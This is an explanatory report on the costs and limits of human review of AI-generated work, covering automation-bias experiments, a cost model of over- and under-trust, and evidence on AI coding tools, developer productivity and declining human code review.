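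Taking a majority vote among several reviewers doesn't solve the problem if each of them misses most of the targets. In one of the laboratory experiments, individuals missed 51.1% on average. If three such reviewers worked independently, their majority vote would miss 51.6%. If one objection were enough to flag an item, the three would miss only 13%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

These experiments used images, and it is unclear how far their results apply to AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The catch rate alone doesn't show whether physicians missed the other errors because errors were rare. A direct test would compare reviewers' performance on the same kind of draft at different error rates.

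Missing rare errors during a check is different from deciding that a check isn't worthwhile. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the true error rate of the drafts, it checked little at low rates and nearly everything at high rates, switching abruptly close to the rate at which checking became worthwhile. A reviewer who checks a draft and misses the error has still used the time that skipping the check would have saved.

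Even if the effect were as strong for text, a more accurate AI would still leave fewer errors in the finished work. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 drafts and miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If half of the drafts contain an error, they miss 35 errors, and if 1% do, they miss 3. But at 12 minutes per draft, they spend 200 hours in both cases. That works out to 26 minutes for each of the 465 errors they find in the first case, and nearly 29 hours for each of the 7 they find in the second. If a missed error takes ten hours to undo, checking the more accurate drafts saves 70 hours, which is less than the 200 hours it takes.

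### Fatigue over a session

Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less accurate at face matching the longer they worked at it. Their own participants took about 22 minutes on average, and Swaroop's puzzles lasted 20, so neither experiment shows much about how reviewers perform after hours of work. Lapses of attention can matter much sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

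An organisation can look for fatigue in its own records. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends comparing reviewers' daily workload with their error rates, setting a limit below the point where errors start to rise, and occasionally planting errors to detect any later decline. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, the organisation needs a total of about 160 planted errors, half in the morning and half in the afternoon, to detect the difference reliably. One reviewer who checks 30 drafts a day, 5% of them with a planted error, would need more than 100 working days to reach that total, while ten reviewers could reach it in eleven days.

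## How trust changes the amount of checking

A reviewer needs some idea of how often the AI is wrong to decide how long to check a draft. In Lijo's basic model, the reviewer knows the true error rate, but real reviewers usually have to guess it from past drafts, what colleagues and vendors tell them, and how convincing the text looks.

### Beliefs and behaviour

Over-trust means believing that an AI errs less often than it does, and under-trust means believing that it errs more often. Researchers can't observe these beliefs directly, so they usually measure behavior instead. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong suggestions that people accept. People under-rely when they reject correct suggestions.

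Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the available evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from it. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Reviewers can rely on an AI too much without trusting it too much. A reviewer may know that the AI is often wrong and still approve its draft, because checking is tedious and someone else will deal with the consequences. Telling that reviewer the true error rate won't lead to more careful checking.

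Trust affects both whether reviewers check AI output and how thoroughly they check it. A reviewer who thinks errors are rare enough may not check at all. One who does check may stop sooner, or read without really expecting to find errors.

### What a wrong belief costs

Lijo works out the cost of over-trust by giving the reviewer a false belief and leaving the rest of the model alone. The AI's true error rate is q, but the reviewer believes it is q/m, so with m = 10 the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are. Putting q/m into the formula for the best checking time gives:

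k × ln(q / (m × threshold)) = k × ln(q / threshold) − k × ln(m)

The reviewer therefore checks for k × ln(m) minutes less than they should. They stop when the chance of a remaining error is m times the threshold, so the extra escaped errors per draft come to (m − 1) × threshold. Each one costs c − R minutes more than it would have if the reviewer had found it. Since the threshold is k/(c − R), these errors cost k(m − 1) minutes per draft. Subtracting the checking time saved leaves:

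loss from over-trust = k(m − 1 − ln m)

With k = 5 and m = 10, the extra errors add 45 minutes per draft and the shorter check saves 11.5, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The reviewer's recorded time still falls by about 12 minutes, because the check is shorter and the reviewer finds fewer errors to repair.

The same formula covers under-trust when m is less than 1. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are (m = 0.1) checks for 11.5 minutes too long but saves 4.5 minutes by preventing errors, for a net loss of only 7 minutes. The table uses the figures from Lijo's earlier example and a true error rate of 10%.

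| Error rate the reviewer believes | Checking time | Escaped errors | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 51.8 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 1.7% | 19.9 min |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.42% | 19.3 min |
| 100% | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 25.4 min |

Misjudging an AI's reliability by a factor of two hardly matters in either direction. Misjudging it by a factor of ten matters a lot, and much more when the reviewer trusts the AI too much. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust an AI too little than too much.

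That advice depends on the AI being fairly unreliable. The formula for over-trust holds only while the true error rate is above m times the threshold, or 8.5% here. Below that, the over-trusting reviewer skips the check altogether, and the loss shrinks as the AI improves. At a true error rate of 2%, over-trust by a factor of ten loses 2.5 minutes per draft, while under-trust by the same factor still loses 7. The two losses are equal at an error rate of about 3%, and below that under-trust loses more time, at least with the figures used here.

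The exact numbers also depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with time. But Lijo proves that over-trust never makes a reviewer slower or more accurate, however that chance grows.

### An AI reviewer with false information

Lijo tested this prediction by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures. The experiment is evidence about AI reviewers, not about people. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures, at 27 minutes, was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

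Of the 40 drafts, 12 (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on the same drafts, looked up nothing in 29 of them, and missed the wrong figure in 9 of the 12. Based on the time estimates in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work.

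The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, and the problem came entirely from the false error rate. At 3%, sending a draft unchecked loses 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. In a third version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. The reviewer still made 7.0 fewer lookups than when it had the true rate, and 17.5% of briefs went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

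The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. It missed errors only where it hadn't looked, so false trust made it check less but didn't make it more willing to accept an error it had seen. Lijo tested only one model, with planted errors and with the costs written into the model's instructions.

### What makes people check

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, which was wrong in a fifth of the mazes in the first experiment. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a participant could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

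People who saw the path highlighted accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes. Seeing it made no clear difference on smaller mazes, presumably because they were already easy to solve. Written directions ("left, left, up") were harder to follow than a highlighted path, and people given them accepted more wrong suggestions. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

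The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave them no feedback during the main task, so that differences in trust wouldn't affect the results. People therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, as Lijo's model assumes, even when their opinion of the AI stays the same.

The effort of correcting an error matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group let more wrong figures stand but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

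About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for time spent on the task. This differs from Lijo's AI reviewer, whose false trust had its effect entirely through skipped lookups. A person who likes AI may look at the same table for as long as a sceptic and still accept the wrong number. The sceptics, however, rejected more correct figures.

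Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people judged the next seven. Workers received no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to change their mind about the AI. A bonus made no difference either, but it was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate tenth of workers, which is a weaker incentive than paying for each correct answer.

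### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Online workers have little at stake, so they may check less than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found some support for this. Nine of the studies it collected reported automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and any bias found in other studies of that kind was much weaker.

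Experts can still make serious mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations.

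The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

Automation bias may explain only part of the difference between the groups. The comparison group received ordinary ChatGPT advice, which may have improved its scores, so a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation could still have done worse than one who received good advice. The study would have needed a third group without AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

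*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect among 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

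Other studies have found smaller effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical decision software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. In their own experiment, pathologists seldom abandoned a correct judgement because of bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so no single percentage describes all reviewers.

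### Trust in an unchecked literature review

It is also unclear how many people would skip a check if they could. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, about CoSLR, a system that uses AI agents to produce literature reviews. CoSLR requires the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but each approval takes only a single confirmation.

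After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nineteen people chose 1 or 2, 22 chose 3, and 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5.

People who trusted the unchecked output more also expected to save more time (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match). They may have been planning to check less, which would save time whether or not the output was sound. But people enthusiastic about AI may also have rated everything highly, and Islam and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations.

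The survey shows that users can be quite willing to rely on unchecked output even when a tool has compulsory approval steps. It doesn't show that 35% of participants over-trusted CoSLR, because nobody measured how accurate its output was and their trust may have been justified. Nobody observed whether they skipped checks either, and some may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three required approvals. The expected savings are also guesses, since no participant completed a full review. Islam and colleagues suggest demanding more of users at the riskiest steps, for example by making them open a cited source before approving the final text.

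### Stated confidence and explanations

Reviewers can read an AI's statement of how sure it is in almost no time, but they don't reliably use it to focus their checking on the doubtful parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking the uncertainty of the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the AI's doubts as a substitute for checking.

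*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but none generally helped people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin's new agent interface also raised confidence without helping people catch more errors.

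*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, but a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend still leaves the person unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier comparisons. In all five where the explanation made the AI's answer checkable, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence score worked just as well without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, and five successes is a small number.

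### Links to sources

Sources help a reviewer check an AI's answer only if the reviewer opens them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with three links, which mostly led to accurate information. The table shows the results for AI answers without an explanation.

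| | No links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Time when the AI was wrong | 53 s | 83 s |
| Time when the AI was right | 63 s | 74 s |

Links therefore helped with both kinds of answer. Across all answers, people with links took about 21 seconds longer per question and were right 8 percentage points more often, or roughly four extra minutes for each additional correct answer. Links save time overall if a wrong answer would take longer than that to correct.

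The source links could have helped much more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question. When the AI was wrong, they got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

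Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

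Showing reviewers the relevant passage saves them from opening and searching a document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared such passages with AI explanations, and with giving people only the original document. Passages and explanations both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss more of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. Of the remedies researchers have tested, showing the passage most clearly saves time as well as reducing reliance.

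### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after using the AI, with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, and those who could use the AI from the start took 631. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when six participants who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded.

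The extra time didn't produce better answers. Physicians who answered first scored 82% after seeing the AI's view, up from 75% before, while those who started with the AI scored 85%. The AI scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so its advice was usually worth taking, and the trial is a poor test of how well people resist bad advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed alien-medicine puzzles, where bad advice was common, people who answered first followed less of it.

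Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis seemed to lean towards the physician's first answer, which participants had pasted in with the case, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. A second opinion is worth less if the first has influenced it, so it is safer not to show the AI the reviewer's answer until it has given its own.

For long documents, this remedy takes too much work to apply to everything. An analyst who writes the whole brief before looking at the AI's version has saved no effort. But committing first to a single judgement, such as which of three companies had the highest margin, might take only a few minutes.

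### Planted errors

Planted errors let reviewers discover that they have been missing mistakes. Suppose an organisation adds one draft with a planted error for every 20 real ones. At 12.3 minutes per check, the extra draft adds 37 seconds of checking per real draft. Preparing it adds another 30 seconds if that takes ten minutes. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who raises their estimate of the error rate from 1% to 5%, when the true rate is 10%, saves 32 minutes per draft, far more than the 67 seconds the planted errors would add.

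It is unknown whether planted errors would change a reviewer's beliefs that much. The closest evidence is the field experiment with blood-cell images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, where people missed fewer cancerous cells after the researchers put more of them into the feedback images. Planted errors can also make a reviewer check too much. If the AI errs in only 0.5% of drafts but the reviewer acts as though it were 5%, the reviewer spends 9 minutes checking each draft and loses about 6 minutes per draft compared with not checking at all.

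### When less checking is reasonable

Skipping a check can be the right decision, and much of what looks like over-trust may be a sound decision of this kind. In one case in Lijo's experiment, an AI model wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own. A reviewer with no information about this record checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the brief alone, which also produced no errors. After 140 clean briefs, Lijo could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile.

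Laboratory experiments can make reasonable people look gullible because researchers include many AI errors in order to study them. The AI's advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group of physicians, and in half of the questions with source links. Someone who is used to tools that are wrong 5% of the time, and who checks accordingly, will accept many bad answers in such an experiment. The average harm is also smaller in ordinary use. If flawed advice lowers a physician's score by 28 points on the cases it affects, and those are 5% of all cases, the average loss is 1.4 points, though the loss on the affected cases is still 28.

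People can also check less because the stakes are low. The consultants who worked faster with GPT-4 and were more often wrong may have over-trusted it, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and decided that a fictional company wasn't worth more effort. Lijo points out that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations, and that an experiment to do so would have to vary the stakes or tell people the true error rate.

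The objection holds only if the believed error rate has some basis and the person who skips the check considers the harm errors do to everyone else. It takes about 30 audits that find no errors to establish even that the error rate is below 10%, and the CoSLR participants had only 15 minutes with the system.

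## Measured effects in software development

Software teams keep better records of review than most offices because the systems that store their code log who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it took effect. Researchers have used these logs and randomised trials to measure how AI changes developers' output and how much of that output people review.

### From writing code to releasing it

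A developer who fixes a bug or adds a feature saves the work in small batches called commits. When the change is ready, the developer opens a pull request so that colleagues can read it before it joins the shared program. A reviewer can ask for corrections, comment or approve. Someone then merges the change, and the team later packages many merged changes into a release, the version that users install.

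Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 24. If AI doubles the number written to 40, the team can still merge only 24, so output rises by 20% and the other 16 changes wait for review. If the reviewers could handle only 20, output would not rise.

Teams whose developers both write and review code can increase their output more. If a change takes three hours to write and one to review, 80 hours of work produce 20 changes. If AI halves the writing time, the same 80 hours produce 32 changes, a gain of 60%. The hour of review limits the gain, just as checking time limits the speedup on a single task.

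### The slowdown of early 2025

In the trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers took 19% longer with AI. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Each of the 16 developers listed real bug reports and feature requests from a project they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. Because the developers defined the work before the toss, AI couldn't improve the result by producing wordier code or splitting one job into several. The 246 issues took two hours each on average.

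Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning made worse forecasts, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were better at judging which issues would take longer. Their forecasts for individual issues correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

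Checking AI output explains only part of the slowdown. If an issue takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, developers spend about 11 of the 119 minutes (9%) reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 5 (4%) waiting. Without either, the issue would still take about 103 minutes. These percentages come from recordings of only 74 issues, and the 9% excludes time spent testing and debugging AI-written code.

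Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Good changes relied heavily on unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't use. By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that 96 Google engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

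METR's trial counted the time developers spent on a change before and after a colleague reviewed it, but not the colleague's time. Lijo looked at how long developers spent on corrections after review, which gives some idea of how much work reviewers sent back. On the 230 issues with this information, developers spent 14.9 minutes on corrections when they could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance.

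### Why the same data give 19% or 24%

Lijo reproduced METR's 19% figure from the published data and also got 24% from the same 246 issues by comparing total hours. METR's figure is a geometric mean, which describes the effect on a typical issue.

For example, suppose two issues each take 60 minutes by hand, and with AI one takes 36 minutes and the other 144. The times change by factors of 0.6 and 2.4. Their geometric mean is √(0.6 × 2.4) = 1.2, so the typical issue takes 20% longer. But the total time rises from 120 minutes to 180, which is 50% longer. The geometric mean gives less weight to the issue that took much longer with AI.

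Something similar happened in METR's data, where times varied more when developers could use AI. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, total hours rise by a factor of:

1.188 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.23

That accounts for most of the difference between 19% and 24%. A manager paying for the hours needs the total, but a developer starting an issue may care more about the typical case.

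A third figure, 34%, compares the raw averages and is too high because random assignment happened to give the AI group longer issues. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for those issues and 106 for the others. Both the 19% and the 24% correct for this difference. With only 16 developers, even the direction of the effect is less certain than the headline figure implies. METR's 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, but Lijo's, which uses a method designed for small samples, runs from −0.2% to 42% and so includes zero.

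### What METR has measured since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change in time.

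METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

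A trial can miss most of a real gain if developers withhold tasks that benefit from AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other six, saving 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that benefit, the trial covers only seven tasks and shows a saving of 7%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it calls them very weak evidence of how large the gain is.

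Agents also make time harder to record. A developer may start an agent on one issue and work on another for an hour while it runs. It is unclear whether that hour belongs to the first issue, the second or both, and some participants had trouble deciding what to report.

An individual re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speedup under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

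METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent suggested that they were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR's analyst considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People may use an agent for work they would never have done by hand, so the time saved on that work isn't time they would otherwise have spent.

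In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

### More pull requests per engineer

Where nearly everyone already uses AI, researchers can compare heavy and light use by the same person. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) does this for 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employs all three researchers. The researchers counted how often each engineer used the Copilot coding assistant in each of 43 weeks in 2025.

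| Copilot interactions in the week | Completed pull requests, compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

The comparison controls for the time engineers spent using web browsers and coding software, so it measures output per hour of effort. It doesn't count any hours that Copilot freed for other work.

An engineer may use Copilot more in weeks when work is going well. To test for this, Heilman and colleagues checked whether AI use in Word, Teams and other office software predicted pull requests, and it hardly did. An engineer's Copilot use was associated with a rise of only 1–2% in teammates' pull requests, so a deadline shared by the whole team is an unlikely explanation.

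The evidence on reviewing is harder to interpret. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers weren't producing more by neglecting review. But the same pattern would appear if engineers simply got more of everything done in those weeks. The researchers didn't measure how carefully engineers read the code.

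*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) is much broader in scope and finds a much smaller effect. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by only 3.6%.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed code through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects about six months after adoption, taken from the paper's May 2026 version.

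| AI tool | Lines of code changed | Commits | Pull requests opened | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents, which the developer supervises | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents, which work alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | not measured |
| All three added together | +1,630% | +180% | +150% | +30% |

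People cite two pairs of figures from this research. One pair, which adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool, is a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The other, which covers interactive agents alone, is a 741% rise in lines of code and a 20% rise in releases.

The 180% rise in commits somewhat overstates the contrast with the 30% rise in releases, because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

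Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work that AI doesn't speed up. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the current stage's output grows by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Tripling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 53%, and multiplying it by 100 raises output by only 59%. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

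Agents have done better than that because they also help at later stages, for instance by opening pull requests themselves. The model also doesn't account for people moving from writing code to the stages where work is piling up. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends such a shift, with smaller coding teams and more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

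It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from review. The researchers counted pull requests when developers opened them, so the drop from commits to pull requests happened before any colleague had to approve the change. Review could explain some of the later gap, between 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases with interactive agents, but so could testing, packaging and deciding what to release. Teams may also have put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates what they delivered.

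The increase in new software hasn't yet led to more use. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to use more apps.

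### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 to examine what happened. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

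The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. How much AI contributed is less certain. He et al. compared developers who adopted AI with their colleagues in the same months and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to adopting and using it. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time and could have come from better models, AI tools that the logs didn't cover, or causes unrelated to AI.

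Developers don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting each change into several pull requests, which would have raised the count without more work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working time explains only part of the increase. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes from an average of 4.7 hours. On this rough measure, working time rose by about 22% while pull requests doubled, so each pull request took about 40% less time.

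That estimate includes time spent reviewing, so the extra checking didn't cancel the gain at this company. But it doesn't account for any problems that errors caused later, and part of the saving came from reviewing less.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

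The gains also grew with use, starting at about 12% when developers first used AI. He and colleagues found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users when better models came out, though by the end few non-users were left for comparison. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and they attribute the rise more to better models than to practice.

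### What happened to review

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Because the volume of pull requests grew, these percentages can misleadingly suggest that people stopped reviewing. The table applies them to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that replaced them, and shows roughly what became of each group.

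| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Almost all of the additional pull requests were either approved by a reviewer who wrote nothing or received no human review. The median reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

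A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong. About half of the company's pull requests received silent approvals even before the target. The researchers had no record of how long reviewers spent reading. But reviewers with twice as many changes to review and little extra time must have spent less time on each one, unless they had spare time before or gave up other work.

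Software took over some of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some changes by itself. In April 2026, 32% of pull requests had no human reviewer and 16% had no automated review, so at least 16% had only an automated review and at most 16% had no review at all.

AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to merging, even when comparing changes of similar size by the same person in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of correction. He et al. think reviewers had a growing backlog. The 20% measures elapsed time, not reviewing effort. AI may also have written the more complicated changes.

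The company's average delay eventually fell because fewer changes went through commented human review, not because people reviewed faster. Through early 2025, nine out of ten changes with such a review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

### What reverts miss

Developers can revert a merged change that causes trouble, restoring the code to its earlier state. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the beginning, though that share should have grown if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose faster.

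This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best remedy. They often fix the problem with a new change instead, especially if other code already depends on the original one. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Code that works but is needlessly complicated causes no revert, although it slows down everyone who edits it later.

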